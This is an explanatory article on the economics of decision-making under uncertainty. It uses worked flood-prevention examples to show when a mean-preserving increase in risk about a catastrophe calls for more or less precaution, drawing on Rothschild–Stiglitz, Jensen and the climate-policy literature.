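# Does more uncertainty about a catastrophe justify more precaution?

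## What does it mean for a danger to become more uncertain but no worse on average?

In the economics of risk, prevention is any costly action that lowers the probability or size of a loss, such as building a sea wall or delaying a product's release for a safety test. How much prevention is worth buying depends on the buyer's beliefs about the danger. The average estimate of the harm can rise, or it can stay the same while the possibilities around it become more spread out. Economists call the second change an increase in risk and have studied it since about 1970. Its effect on choices is a problem in comparative statics, the study of how the best choice changes when one feature of the problem changes.

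Suppose two planners are preparing for a flood. One is sure it will cause a loss of $10 billion. The other gives even odds to losses of $5 billion and $15 billion, so the expected loss is the same. The possible $15 billion loss is not by itself a reason for the unsure planner to spend more on prevention, because that planner considers a $5 billion loss just as likely.

The same question arises for danger from advanced AI. People who appeal to uncertainty in that debate often don't say whether their average estimate of the harm has risen or only the spread around it. A higher average is a familiar reason for more prevention. To tell whether a wider spread around the same average is also a reason, we need to define "more spread out" exactly.

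### Expected utility, curvature and marginal benefit

Most of the theory assumes that planners maximize expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a planner's utility from a loss L is −L², a sure loss of 10 has a utility of −100, while even odds of losing 5 or 15 have an expected utility of −125 (the average of −25 and −225), so the planner prefers the sure loss.

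The reason is the function's shape. The average of a convex function over a spread of values is higher than its value at the mean. For example, the squares of 5 and 15 average 125, while the square of their mean, 10, is 100. For a concave function, the average is lower than the value at the mean. The square roots of 5 and 15 average about 3.05, while the square root of 10 is about 3.16. This is Jensen's inequality, which *Notes on selected topics in decision-making under uncertainty* (Border, 2016) proves in a few lines. A concave curve never rises above the straight line that touches it at the mean. The line's average height over the gamble equals its height at the mean, so the curve's average height cannot be greater than its own height there.

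Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Under expected utility, it is equivalent to having a concave utility function. A utility function that is concave in wealth is also concave in losses, because wealth is a fixed sum minus the loss and flipping a curve from left to right leaves it concave.

The other concept is the marginal benefit of prevention. Let x be the amount of prevention and θ the uncertain parameter, an unknown feature of the danger such as its severity. The marginal benefit is the harm that one more unit of prevention avoids for a given θ. If θ is the size of the loss and one more unit removes a tenth of it, the marginal benefit is 0.5 when θ is 5 and 1.5 when θ is 15.

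### The Rothschild–Stiglitz definition

The standard account of greater uncertainty comes from *Increasing Risk*, by the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970). They started from several intuitions about when a random quantity Y is riskier than a random quantity X, and proved that three of them are equivalent. According to Grant and Quiggin (2005), two other pairs of economists, Hadar and Russell, and Hanoch and Levy, independently derived the same condition in 1969.

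One intuition is that Y is X plus noise, meaning that Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where Z averages zero whatever value X takes. They describe this as taking a lottery ticket and replacing some of its prizes with further tickets, each worth on average exactly the prize it replaces. The unsure planner's belief fits this description because it is the sure 10 plus a coin flip that adds or subtracts 5. Only the distributions have to match, so nobody needs to have reached the wider belief by adding noise to the narrower one.

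Another definition is that every risk averter prefers X to Y, meaning that the expected utility of X is at least as high as that of Y for every concave utility function. This test is demanding because it must hold both for people who are barely risk averse and for people who care only about the very worst outcomes.

The remaining one is that Y has more weight in the tails. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the average. An increase in risk is any change that can result from a series of these spreads. The definition allows a series because, if Y is riskier than X and a third quantity is riskier than Y, the third should also count as riskier than X, even when no single spread leads from X to it.

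A calculation settles whether one distribution is an increase in risk over another. Let F(x) be the probability that the loss is at most x under the narrower belief, and G(x) the same probability under the wider one. Now accumulate the difference G − F from the lowest possible loss up to a level y:

T(y) = ∫ [G(x) − F(x)] dx, taken from the lowest loss up to y.

T(y) must equal zero at the highest possible loss, which guarantees equal averages, and it must never be negative, which guarantees that the change is a spread. The calculation for the two planners is as follows.

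| Loss level y | F(y), sure planner | G(y), unsure planner | T(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 12.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The running total climbs to 2.5, comes back to zero and is never negative, so the unsure planner's belief is an increase in risk.

When the averages are equal, T(y) is also how much more losses exceed y, on average, under the wider belief than under the narrower one. For example, when y = 10, the sure planner's loss never exceeds y and the unsure planner's exceeds it by 5 half of the time, so T(10) is 2.5, as in the table. An insurer who covers everything above a deductible would expect to pay out at least as much under the wider belief, whatever the deductible is.

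That reading helps prove that the three conditions are equivalent. Given any value of X, Jensen's inequality implies that a risk averter prefers X to X plus noise, and averaging over the values of X extends this preference to the whole gamble. If every risk averter prefers X to Y, then so do those who care only about how far an outcome falls short of some level y, and their preferences at each level give the condition on T(y). Finally, Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that when this condition holds, a series of small spreads leads from X to Y, or as close to Y as one likes. Each spread amounts to adding noise, so the whole series does too.

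Risk can increase even when a planner seems more confident about the outcome. Suppose a planner gives even odds to losses of 9 and 11. Now the 9 becomes a nine-in-ten chance of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of 0, and the 11 becomes a nine-in-ten chance of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of 20. Neither change alters the average loss. The planner is now 90 per cent sure that the loss will be exactly 10, with a 5 per cent chance of nothing and a 5 per cent chance of 20. Every risk-averse planner would prefer the original odds. This may well be the important case for catastrophes, because small added chances of extreme outcomes count as more risk even when most of the probability has moved to the centre.

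### A gap in the proof

The original proof contained a mistake, which the opening example exposes. Rothschild and Stiglitz's elementary spread uses four points. It takes probability from two different points in the middle and moves one portion down and the other up. The planner who is sure of 10 has only one point to take probability from, so no four-point step can begin the change to even odds of 5 and 15, even though that change is clearly a spread.

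Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, traced the fault to a strict inequality that should have been weak. They proposed a three-point spread, which moves probability from a single point to both sides of it. *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"* (Rasmusen, 2019) reproduces a letter in which Rothschild conceded that there was "a glitch in our proof". Rasmusen and Petrakis also believed, wrongly, that three-point and four-point spreads were interchangeable. According to Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, Deb and Seo found a counterexample in 2011 showing that the step from the integral condition to a series of spreads fails with four-point spreads, although it holds with three-point ones.

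Abe then gave a direct construction for distributions with finitely many outcomes. Each step starts with the lowest outcome that has too little probability compared with the target, the next one up that has too much, and the next above that with too little. Probability is moved from the middle outcome to the outer two, keeping the average fixed, until at least one of the three matches the target. The procedure ends after finitely many steps. The equivalence between noise, universal dislike and the integral condition therefore stands, and the repair does not change how economists use it.

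### Why variance is not enough

Many people would measure uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An increase in risk always raises variance, because squared distance is a convex function. The converse fails. Rasmusen (2003), in *Lecture Notes on Risk, G601 Industrial Organization*, has a small example with two gambles over consumption, each with four equally likely outcomes:

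- 1, 3, 4 and 6, with a variance of 3.25
- 2, 2, 3 and 7, with a variance of 4.25

Both gambles average 3.5. A person with logarithmic utility prefers the one with the higher variance, because its outcomes have a product of 84, compared with 72 for the other, and a higher product means a higher average logarithm. But a person whose utility from consumption c is 1000c − c² prefers the gamble with the lower variance. Since these two people are both risk averse and disagree, neither gamble is riskier in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense.

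Suppose the same numbers are losses from a disaster. A planner who can absorb a loss of up to 2 cares only about the excess over 2. That excess averages 1.75 for the low-variance list (1, 3, 4, 6) and 1.5 for the high-variance list (2, 2, 3, 7), so the low-variance list is worse for this planner. A planner who can absorb a loss of up to 6 would be harmed only by the loss of 7, so the high-variance list is worse for that planner. The running integral from the low-variance list to the high-variance one reflects this disagreement, falling to −0.25 at a loss of 2 and later rising to +0.25.

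Rothschild and Stiglitz proved the general result that whenever the running integral changes sign between two distributions with the same mean, some risk averters prefer one and some prefer the other. Their ordering therefore leaves some pairs unranked. Ranking by variance puts every pair in order, but leaves out this disagreement. So even when two experts have the same average estimate of a danger, risk averters may not all agree on which expert is more uncertain.

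Rasmusen's gambles also show why the noise must average zero given each original outcome, not just overall. Adding 1, −1, −1 and 1 to the outcomes 1, 3, 4 and 6 gives 2, 2, 3 and 7. These additions average zero and are uncorrelated with the original outcomes. But they fail the condition because the addition to 4 is always −1, and the change is not an increase in risk.

Princeton University's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* (2007) give another pair of gambles. One pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 and the other pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9, with equal chances for each outcome within a gamble. The three-outcome gamble has the higher variance (5.607 against 5) but the smaller average absolute distance from the mean (1.933 against 2), and someone whose utility has a kink at the mean prefers it. An increase in risk has to raise both measures and the average of every other convex function.

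Variance ranks gambles correctly in some special cases. One is when people have quadratic utility. Another is when two distributions have the same shape and differ only by a uniform stretch around the mean, as two bell curves do. Beliefs about catastrophes have long, lopsided tails and often will not meet this same-shape requirement.

### Spreads and shifts

A change of belief can also shift the whole distribution towards larger losses. Suppose the unsure planner adds 5 to both estimates and now gives even odds to 10 and 20. For every level of loss, the chance of exceeding it is at least as high as before, and for some levels it is higher. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers smaller losses dislikes the change, whatever their attitude to risk.

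A spread raises the chance of exceeding some levels of loss and lowers the chance of exceeding others. When the belief moves from a certain loss of 10 to even odds of losing 5 or 15, the chance of losing more than 12 rises from zero to one half, while the chance of losing more than 7 falls from certainty to one half. MIT's *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of lecture notes on wealth, contrasts an upward shift, which leaves the person with at least as much in every case, with noise, which may bring a gain or a loss.

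In practice, greater uncertainty and a higher average loss often occur together. Suppose the unsure planner hears of a new way for the dam to fail, and now assigns a probability of one quarter to a loss of 5, one half to 15 and one quarter to 25. The planner might well describe this as having become more uncertain, since the range of possible losses has doubled, but the average loss has also risen from 10 to 15. We can split the change into a shift that adds 5 to every loss and a spread that then adds or subtracts 5 on a coin flip. If the planner now wants a higher dam, the shift alone may explain why.

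### Disliking a risk and acting against it

The theorem shows that every risk averter dislikes an increase in risk, but not that risk averters will do more to prevent the loss. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1971) took up that question separately in *Increasing risk II*. A risk averter dislikes the increase because it lowers expected utility, but chooses x according to how much one more unit would raise expected utility, which depends on how the marginal benefit of x varies with θ.

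Suppose both planners have the utility −L², and each unit of prevention reduces the loss by one unit, whatever its size. Let x, the amount of prevention, be no more than 5. The sure planner's expected utility is −(10 − x)². The unsure planner's is the average of −(5 − x)² and −(15 − x)², or −(10 − x)² − 25. The unsure planner is worse off by 25 at every level of prevention and would give something up to remove the uncertainty. But because that gap is constant, another unit of prevention benefits both planners equally. If the sacrifice it requires also lowers their utility equally, they will choose the same amount.

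## When does more uncertainty about harm call for more prevention?

The two planners with utility −L² chose the same amount of prevention because one more unit was worth the same to both. Rothschild and Stiglitz published the general test behind this result in 1971. They had first circulated it in 1969, in a single discussion paper that also contained their definition of risk.

The test is easiest to follow for a risk-neutral planner, who wants the lowest total cost on average and doesn't mind how much the cost varies. (A risk-averse planner applies the same test to utility instead of money, which brings in further terms.) Let c(x) be the cost of prevention and D(x, θ) the damage that remains after it. The planner chooses x to minimise

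c(x) + E[D(x, θ)],

where E stands for the average over the planner's beliefs about θ. It pays to add prevention until the last unit costs as much as it saves on average. This gives the first-order condition

c′(x) = E[−D_x(x, θ)].

Here c′(x) is the cost of one more unit of prevention, and D_x is the rate at which damage changes as x increases. Prevention reduces damage, so D_x is negative and −D_x is the marginal benefit of prevention. The planner's beliefs about θ affect the condition only through the average marginal benefit. If a change in beliefs leaves that average unchanged at every x, the best x does not change either, even if expected damage rises a lot.

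### The test and its proof

An increase in risk never lowers the best x if the marginal benefit −D_x is convex in θ at every level of x, and never raises it if the marginal benefit is concave. If the marginal benefit is linear in θ, the best x doesn't change.

In the convex case, an increase in risk never lowers the average of a convex function of θ, so the average marginal benefit is at least as high as before at every x. Under the old beliefs, going from any lower level x′ up to the old best choice, x*, was worth its cost. Under the new beliefs, the cost is the same, and the average damage avoided is at least as large, because it is the sum of the average marginal benefits between x′ and x*. Going up to x* is therefore still worth its cost, and no lower level is better than x*. The concave case follows from the same argument with the direction reversed.

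If the marginal benefit is strictly convex, more uncertainty raises the best x when x can be adjusted freely and costs change smoothly. Otherwise, the best x may not change, for example because the planner is already doing everything possible.

Convexity is also necessary for the result to hold for every spread. Suppose that at some level of x the marginal benefit is not convex in θ. Then there are two values of θ whose average marginal benefit is lower than the marginal benefit at some point between them. A planner who is sure of the point in between, and whose costs make this x the best choice, will do less if she comes to believe that θ could be either of the two outer values. *Necessary conditions for comparative statics under uncertainty* (Ormiston and Schlee, 1992) covers more general problems. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three kinds of change in beliefs to move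 a choice in a definite direction, including the mean-preserving contraction, which is the reverse of a spread.

### Three ways to prepare for a flood

The following examples all use the change from a certain θ of 10 to even odds of 5 and 15.

Suppose a town builds a sea wall of height x against a flood of height θ. The damage is half the square of the gap between them, D = (θ − x)²/2, and the wall costs x²/2. The marginal benefit is θ − x and the marginal cost is x, so the best wall is half as high as the average flood. A planner who knows the flood will be 10 therefore builds to 5, and so does a planner who thinks floods of 5 and 15 are equally likely. At that height, one more unit of wall saves 10 if the flood is 15 and nothing if the flood is 5, because the water only just reaches the top. The average saving is 5, the same as for the planner who is sure.

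Uncertainty still doubles the expected damage, even though the best wall stays the same. The sure planner expects damage of 12.5, while the unsure planner faces damage of either 0 or 50, which averages 25. The unsure planner would therefore pay up to 12.5 for a guarantee that the flood will be exactly 10. This holds even though the planner doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average cost, because damage grows with the square of the gap, so a high flood adds more damage than a low flood takes away.

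Now suppose the town digs drainage channels instead. They divert a share x of the water, so an amount θ(1 − x) gets through. The damage is half the square of what gets through, D = θ²(1 − x)²/2, and the channels cost 50x². The marginal benefit is θ²(1 − x), which is convex in θ, and the marginal cost is 100x. Setting them equal on average gives

x = E[θ²] / (100 + E[θ²]).

For the sure planner, E[θ²] is 100 and the best share is 0.50. For the unsure planner, E[θ²] is 125 and the best share is about 0.56. The unsure planner's best share is higher because the expected marginal benefit of diverting water is higher. When the channels divert half of the water, the marginal benefit is 12.5 in the mild flood and 112.5 in the severe one. The average is 62.5, compared with 50 for the sure planner.

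With both the wall and the channels, damage is half the square of the amount of water that gets past the defences, and the sure planner's total cost is 25. But another unit of wall holds back the same amount of water from any flood higher than the wall, while enlarging the channels diverts more water from a larger flood. Because the channels help most when the flood is worst, a spread of possible flood sizes makes them more valuable on average.

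In the last example, a town can move property from a flood plain to higher ground. The property is worth 10 in total, so a flood of severity θ destroys θ or 10, whichever is less. Moving a share x of the property reduces the loss by that share, so D = (1 − x)·min(θ, 10), and costs 10x². The marginal benefit, min(θ, 10), rises with θ up to 10 and is then flat, so it is concave in θ. The marginal cost is 20x. The sure planner moves half of the property. The unsure planner would save 5 per unit of x in the mild flood and only 10 in the severe one, because a flood of severity 15 can't destroy more than the 10 the property is worth. The average is 7.5, so the best share falls from 0.50 to 0.375.

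For any harm that can't exceed total loss, more uncertainty makes prevention less valuable when the expected danger is already near the point of total loss. A danger that turns out smaller than expected does less harm, but once everything is lost, a larger one does no more.

| | Sea wall | Channels | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best x | 5 → 5 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.375 |
| Expected damage with no prevention | 50 → 62.5 | 50 → 62.5 | 10 → 7.5 |
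| Expected damage at the best x | 12.5 → 25 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 5 → 4.7 |
| Total cost at the best x | 25 → 37.5 | 25 → 27.8 | 7.5 → 6.1 |

The arrows run from the sure planner to the unsure one.

### Total harm and marginal benefit

In the table, the amount that uncertainty adds to the total cost is a poor guide to how the planner should respond. Uncertainty adds the most in the sea wall example, 12.5, but doesn't change the best choice there. With the channels it adds only 2.8, yet the planner does more. The relocation planner is better off with the wider belief, because a milder flood would lower the total cost and a worse one wouldn't raise it.

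In *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*, Gollier and Kimball (2017) frame the general point as a comparison of the average of some function f under two beliefs. When f is utility, the comparison shows which belief leaves a person better off. When f is marginal utility, it shows whether the person will save more for the future. For prevention, the two functions are the damage and the marginal benefit of prevention, which need not curve in the same way.

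Damage and the marginal benefit of prevention can even curve in opposite directions. Suppose a flood of height θ meets a sea wall of height x, causing damage D = (2/3)(θ − x)^1.5, and the wall costs 1.5x². Damage is convex in θ, so uncertainty about θ raises expected damage. But the marginal benefit of a higher wall is the square root of θ − x, which is concave, so uncertainty lowers its expected value. The sure planner builds a wall of height 1, at a total cost of 19.5. Uncertainty raises the unsure planner's expected total cost to about 21.6 but lowers the best wall height slightly, to 0.96, so this planner is worse off and spends less on prevention.

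The average of θ was 10 in every example, but the table's row for damage with no prevention shows that the average harm from an unprotected flood rose in two examples and fell in the other. This can also mislead, because spreading out one quantity around the same average often changes the average of another. With the channels, we could describe beliefs by the damage an unprotected flood would do, L = θ²/2, instead of by the flood's height. The remaining damage is then L(1 − x)², and the marginal benefit is 2L(1 − x), a straight line in L. A spread in L that leaves its average at 50 therefore has no effect on the best x. Changing θ from a sure 10 to even odds of 5 and 15 did affect the best x, because it raised the average of L from 50 to 62.5.

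The same is true of the relocation, where the average loss fell from 10 to 7.5. So someone who claims that uncertainty has grown while the average stayed the same needs to say which average they mean. If they mean the average severity of the event, the average harm may well have changed, and that change would give even a risk-neutral planner a reason to respond.

The case for more prevention depends on how much of the additional harm another unit of prevention would remove, not only on how much average harm rises. Unprotected damage rises from 50 to 62.5 in both the sea wall and channels examples, but only the channels planner responds to the increase.

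### When the marginal benefit curves both ways

Many dangers do little harm until they pass some threshold, then do a great deal, up to total loss. The marginal benefit of preventing them may be convex over one range of θ and concave over another. In that case, whether more uncertainty calls for more prevention depends on the particular spread of θ.

For example, suppose a river does no harm up to a level of 4. Above that, each unit destroys one unit of property, until at a level of 12 all of the property in the flood plain, worth 8, has gone. The town can again move a share x of the property at a cost of 10x², so the best share is the average loss divided by 20. A planner who is sure of a level of 10 expects a loss of 6 and moves 0.30 of the property. We can spread this belief in two ways and keep its average at 10:

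- Even odds of 5 and 15 give losses of 1 and 8. The average loss is 4.5 and the best share falls to 0.225.
- A one-in-six chance of 0 and a five-in-six chance of 12 give losses of 0 and 8. The average loss is 6.67 and the best share rises to 0.33.

Both cases add risk without changing the average, and the two planners have the same town and the same costs. Yet one should do less prevention than the planner who is certain, and the other should do more.

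We can work out the direction from the running total T(y), which is how much more θ exceeds y, on average, under the wider belief. Suppose the marginal benefit is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. At each kink, multiply the change in slope by T at that point. The sum of these products is the change in the average marginal benefit. In the river example the slope rises by 1 at a level of 4 and falls by 1 at a level of 12. For even odds of 5 and 15, T is 0 at 4 and 1.5 at 12, so the average marginal benefit falls by 1.5. For the belief in 0 or 12, T is 0.67 at 4 and 0 at 12, so it rises by 0.67. With a smooth curve, the sum becomes an integral of the second derivative multiplied by T:

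change in E[−D_x] = ∫ (second derivative of −D_x in θ) · T(θ) dθ.

The theorem follows from this formula because T is never negative. If the marginal benefit is convex everywhere, no term in the sum is negative. When the curvature changes sign, each part of the curve is weighted by T at that point, which depends on both how much probability the spread has moved and how far.

We can also use the formula to see when a cap on losses matters. In the relocation example, the slope falls by 1 at the cap, so the average marginal benefit falls by the value of T at the cap, which is 2.5 when the cap is 10. If the property were worth 12, T would be 1.5 and the best share would fall only from 0.50 to 0.425. If it were worth 15 or more, the spread would have no effect, because neither flood's damage would exceed the cap. The spread would also have no effect if the property were worth 5 or less, because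 every flood the planner considers possible would destroy all of it.

Gollier and Kimball point out that economists can build every increasing concave function by combining capped functions like this one, which have the form min(θ, k), with different caps k. They call such a set of simple functions a basis, and they recommend checking a claim about risk on the basis first, because a claim that holds for each capped function holds for all increasing concave functions.

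If the marginal benefit curves upward in some places and downward in others, economists can still get a definite answer by considering only certain kinds of spread. Gollier and Kimball list several papers from 1980 onwards that did this for an investor choosing how much of a risky asset to hold. Ormiston and Schlee describe a trade-off between restricting what people want and restricting how their beliefs may change. For a catastrophe, either restriction requires knowing something about where the added probability lies.

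### Conditions on the damage function

We can apply the test to a family of problems by writing the damage as a function d of the danger that remains after prevention. Whether more uncertainty calls for more prevention then depends on the shape of d and on whether prevention subtracts from the danger or divides it.

If prevention subtracts, as the wall does, D = d(θ − x). The marginal benefit is d′(θ − x), where d′ is the damage done by one more unit of danger. Its second derivative in θ is the third derivative of d, so a spread raises the best x, or leaves it alone, when

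d‴ ≥ 0.

More uncertainty calls for more prevention only if damage accelerates at an increasing rate, which requires d‴ to be positive. A positive d″ isn't enough, because it only means that damage grows faster and faster. Quadratic damage is on the boundary because its third derivative is zero, which is why the sea wall stayed at 5.

If prevention removes a share of the danger, as the channels do, D = d(m) with m = θ(1 − x). The marginal benefit is θ·d′(m). Differentiating once with respect to θ gives d′(m) + m·d″(m), and differentiating again gives

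(1 − x)·[2d″(m) + m·d‴(m)].

As long as x is below 1, the condition is that 2d″ + m·d‴ is not negative. When damage is convex, this is easier to satisfy than the condition for the wall. The 2d″ term appears because θ now has two effects. A worse danger makes each unit that gets through more harmful, and it gives prevention more units to remove.

Suppose damage grows as a power of the danger, d(m) = m^k, with k greater than 1. If prevention removes a share of the danger, a spread always raises prevention, because 2d″ + m·d‴ equals k²(k − 1)m^(k−2), which is positive. If prevention subtracts a fixed amount from the danger, the effect has the sign of k − 2, so a spread raises prevention when damage grows faster than the square of the danger and lowers it when damage grows more slowly. With k = 1.5, for example, a spread raises prevention in the first case and lowers it in the second.

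These conditions hold only over the range where the formula is a good description. The quadratic formula for the sea wall counts damage even when the wall is higher than the flood. This doesn't affect the example with even odds of 5 and 15, because the best wall, at 5, is exactly as high as the lower flood. Now suppose the odds are even between 2 and 18, and a flood that stays below the top of the wall does no damage. The marginal benefit is then θ − x for the high flood and zero for the low one. The best wall satisfies x = (18 − x)/2, so it rises from 5 to 6. The floor at zero damage makes the marginal benefit convex, just as the cap made it concave.

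A cap doesn't always work against prevention, either. In the relocation example, prevention saves a share of whatever would have been lost, so it is useful however severe the flood is. But a town with property worth 10 might instead rely on channels that cost 20x² and let through θ(1 − x) units of water, each of which destroys one unit of property until nothing remains. A planner who is sure that θ is 20 should build nothing, because diverting less than half of the water saves no property and diverting more costs too much. If the planner instead gives even odds to 5 and 35, the best x rises to 0.0625. The flood of 35 is still overwhelming, but in the flood of 5 the channels save property from the first unit of water they divert. More uncertainty can therefore be a reason to start preventing a danger that seemed certain to overwhelm any affordable defence, because the wider range of possibilities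 includes cases in which prevention works.

The worst case alone doesn't determine whether more uncertainty calls for more or less prevention. A planner has to estimate what one more unit of prevention would achieve in each case, mild and severe, and average the results. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers that average can depend on a third derivative, which people who estimate damages rarely have the data to measure. This difficulty doesn't arise when the uncertain parameter is the probability of a loss of known size, because the average harm is then linear in that probability.

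### Choices made after θ becomes known

So far the planner has had to choose once, without knowing θ. A different problem arises when θ varies but each planner knows their own value before choosing. Suppose a hundred towns each measure their own river and then build channels to suit it. If θ varies more across the towns but its average stays the same, does the average amount of prevention go up?

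The answer depends on the policy function g(θ), the best choice for each known value of θ. A spread in θ lowers the average choice if g is concave and raises it if g is convex. It is hard to tell which case applies because we usually know g only as the solution to an optimization problem. The standard method is to differentiate the first-order condition twice. This requires third derivatives and a smooth, strictly concave payoff, and the resulting expression is often too complicated to interpret.

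Jensen (2018), in *Distributional Comparative Statics*, found a condition that avoids these requirements. (This is the economist Martin Jensen, not the Jensen of the inequality.) Let u(x, θ) be the payoff from choosing x, which for our planner is minus the total cost. Now take the gain from the last small amount δ of prevention:

u(x, θ) − u(x − δ, θ).

The payoff has quasi-concave differences if, for every small δ, this gain is quasi-concave in x and θ together. This means that if the gain is at least a given level at two combinations of x and θ, it is also at least that level everywhere on the straight line between them. Jensen proved that the policy function is concave when the payoff has quasi-concave differences. If minus the payoff has quasi-concave differences, the payoff has quasi-convex differences and the policy function is convex.

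A graph with θ on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis shows why. In the ordinary case, the region where a little more prevention is still worthwhile lies below the policy function, because the planner keeps adding prevention until there is no further gain. If this region is convex, meaning it has no dents, then its upper edge, the policy function, is concave. The argument doesn't require the edge to be smooth. Jensen also allows the payoff to fall, rise and fall again as x increases, which the standard method can't handle.

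In the relocation example, the policy function is min(θ, 10)/20, which has a kink at θ = 10 and so has no second derivative there. The condition still holds, because the gain from the last small amount of relocation is a linear function of x plus a concave function of θ, which makes it concave in the two together. Jensen shows that when payoffs are smooth, it is enough to check whether the marginal payoff is quasi-concave.

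In economic terms, x becomes less effective at raising the payoff as θ grows. Jensen compares this to spending on a necessity such as potatoes, which takes up a smaller share of people's income as they get richer.

He illustrates the effect of beliefs mainly with a forecaster who tries to predict a central bank's interest rate. The bank's committee has private information and knows how it will use it. The forecaster knows the committee's aims but not its information. If the committee reveals less, the forecaster's belief about that information spreads out. With quasi-concave differences, the forecaster's average prediction of the rate then falls, even though the committee is no more uncertain than before.

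The theorem requires each best choice to be unique and above the lowest level allowed. If no prevention is worthwhile for some values of θ, the policy function is zero there and bends upward where it starts to rise, so it is not concave overall. The convex result requires the best choice to stay below the highest level allowed. A planner who already does everything possible against a moderate danger can't do more against a severe one, so the function flattens and is no longer convex.

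### Averaging the best plans is not planning for the average

People often confuse these two problems. They work out the best policy for each possible θ, average those policies, and treat the average as the best policy under uncertainty.

In the channels example, this method gets the direction of the effect wrong. A planner who knew that θ was 5 would divert a share of 25/125, or 0.20, and one who knew it was 15 would divert 225/325, or about 0.69. The average of these shares is 0.45, which is below the 0.50 that is best when θ is certain to be 10, so someone using this method would conclude that uncertainty calls for less prevention. But the best single choice for a planner who doesn't know θ is 0.56, which is more prevention than under certainty.

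The averaged policy also has the highest expected total cost of the three options, at 29.1. The unsure planner's expected total cost is 27.8 at 0.56, and 28.1 if the planner ignores the uncertainty and stays at 0.50. The planner would therefore do better to treat θ as certain than to use the averaged policy.

The simple average is wrong because it gives both floods equal weight, although missing the best x does more harm in the severe one. Missing it by a small amount causes a loss of 62.5 times the square of that amount when θ is 5, and 162.5 times the square when θ is 15. The correct choice weights each flood's best x by both the flood's probability and the loss from missing that x. The severe flood then gets about 72 per cent of the weight instead of half, and the weighted average of 0.20 and 0.69 is 0.56.

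Weighting the separate optima equally is therefore correct when a mistake of a given size causes the same loss whatever θ turns out to be, as in both examples. With the sea wall, the separate optima are 2.5 and 7.5, and their average is the correct height of 5. With relocation, they are 0.25 and 0.50, and their average is the correct share of 0.375.

Jensen's theorem doesn't make the method valid, because the curvature of the policy function shows how variation among rivers affects average prevention across a hundred towns that know their rivers. In the channels example, his condition holds and the policy function is concave as long as θ stays above about 5.8. For even odds of 6 and 14, this concavity puts the average of the separate optima below 0.50, at 0.46, but the best choice for a town that doesn't know which value θ will take is 0.54. More uncertainty about one river would therefore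 increase prevention in that town, even though more variation among rivers would reduce the average across towns.

The error has mattered in climate economics. *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) describes a practice that was common for many years with models that combine the climate and the economy. Researchers drew many values for an unknown feature of the climate, such as how strongly it responds to emissions, found the best emissions policy for each value, and averaged the policies. In every run, the policymaker in the model knew the true value before choosing a policy, so only the researcher was uncertain. Lemoine and Rudik accept that this is a good way to test how sensitive a model is to its assumptions, but say it doesn't show how uncertainty should affect policy.

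They also found that, in a simple two-period version, the two answers would agree only if the later policy responded to the observed temperature exactly as it would to knowledge of the climate's true sensitivity, and if the marginal utility from today's emissions were linear. They think the first condition is unlikely to hold, and most standard utility functions, including those in climate models, don't meet the second.

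Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, measured the error from using the averaged policy in a version of DICE, a widely used model of this kind, with uncertainty about climate damage. They compared it with the best policy for a decision maker who recognises the uncertainty in every period. The averaged policy was wrong in size and could even get the direction of uncertainty's effect wrong. Its advice on what share of emissions to cut and how much to spend on cutting them could also point in opposite directions.

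The channels example contains the same kind of contradiction. The average share of water diverted across the separate optima is 0.45, down from 0.50, but the two informed planners' average spending is 13.0, up from 12.5, because spending grows with the square of x. Uncertainty therefore seems to call for less prevention or more depending on which average we use, although neither average describes a plan that anyone should follow.

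The remedy is to find the single plan that does best on average across all values of θ. Lemoine and Rudik note that some climate modellers have done this with random draws, choosing one path of emissions to maximise expected welfare. This is the right calculation for a planner who must commit to a path at the start.

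## How do risk aversion and prudence change the answer?

The planners who built sea walls and drainage channels were risk neutral, so they valued a dollar of avoided damage equally in a mild flood and a severe one. For a risk-averse planner, a dollar is worth more after a heavy loss, because less money is left. The marginal benefit of prevention is then the money that one more unit of prevention saves, multiplied by marginal utility (the extra utility from one more dollar). As before, a spread in θ raises prevention if the marginal benefit is convex in θ. But whether it is convex now depends partly on the curvature of marginal utility, which risk aversion alone doesn't determine.

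### Saving against a riskier income

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about saving. Suppose a woman earns 100 this year and expects to earn 100 next year. There is no interest, and she values consumption equally in both years. If next year's income is certain, she saves nothing. If it is equally likely to be 50 or 150, how much she saves depends on her utility from consumption c. The table compares quadratic utility, 1000c − c², with logarithmic utility.

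| | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal utility at 50 | 900 | 0.0200 |
| Marginal utility at 100 | 800 | 0.0100 |
| Marginal utility at 150 | 700 | 0.0067 |
| Average over 50 and 150 | 800 | 0.0133 |
| Best saving, sure → unsure | 0 → 0 | 0 → 11.2 |

Both functions are concave, so she dislikes the risk under either. If she couldn't save, she would give up 3.1 of next year's average income to avoid the risk under quadratic utility, and 13.4 under logarithmic utility. But the risk makes her save more only under logarithmic utility. She saves until a dollar spent this year is worth as much as a dollar kept for next year. Under quadratic utility, marginal utility is a straight line, so the spread leaves the average value of a dollar next year unchanged. Under logarithmic utility, marginal utility is convex, so the spread raises that average by a third.

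Risk aversion isn't enough because saving adds the same amount to both outcomes and leaves the gamble unchanged. The extra money helps with the gamble if the gamble lowers her expected utility less when she has more. With quadratic utility, it lowers her expected utility by the same amount however much she has, as it did for the planners with utility −L². With logarithmic utility, it lowers her expected utility by 0.144 when her average consumption is 100 and by only 0.113 when it is 111.

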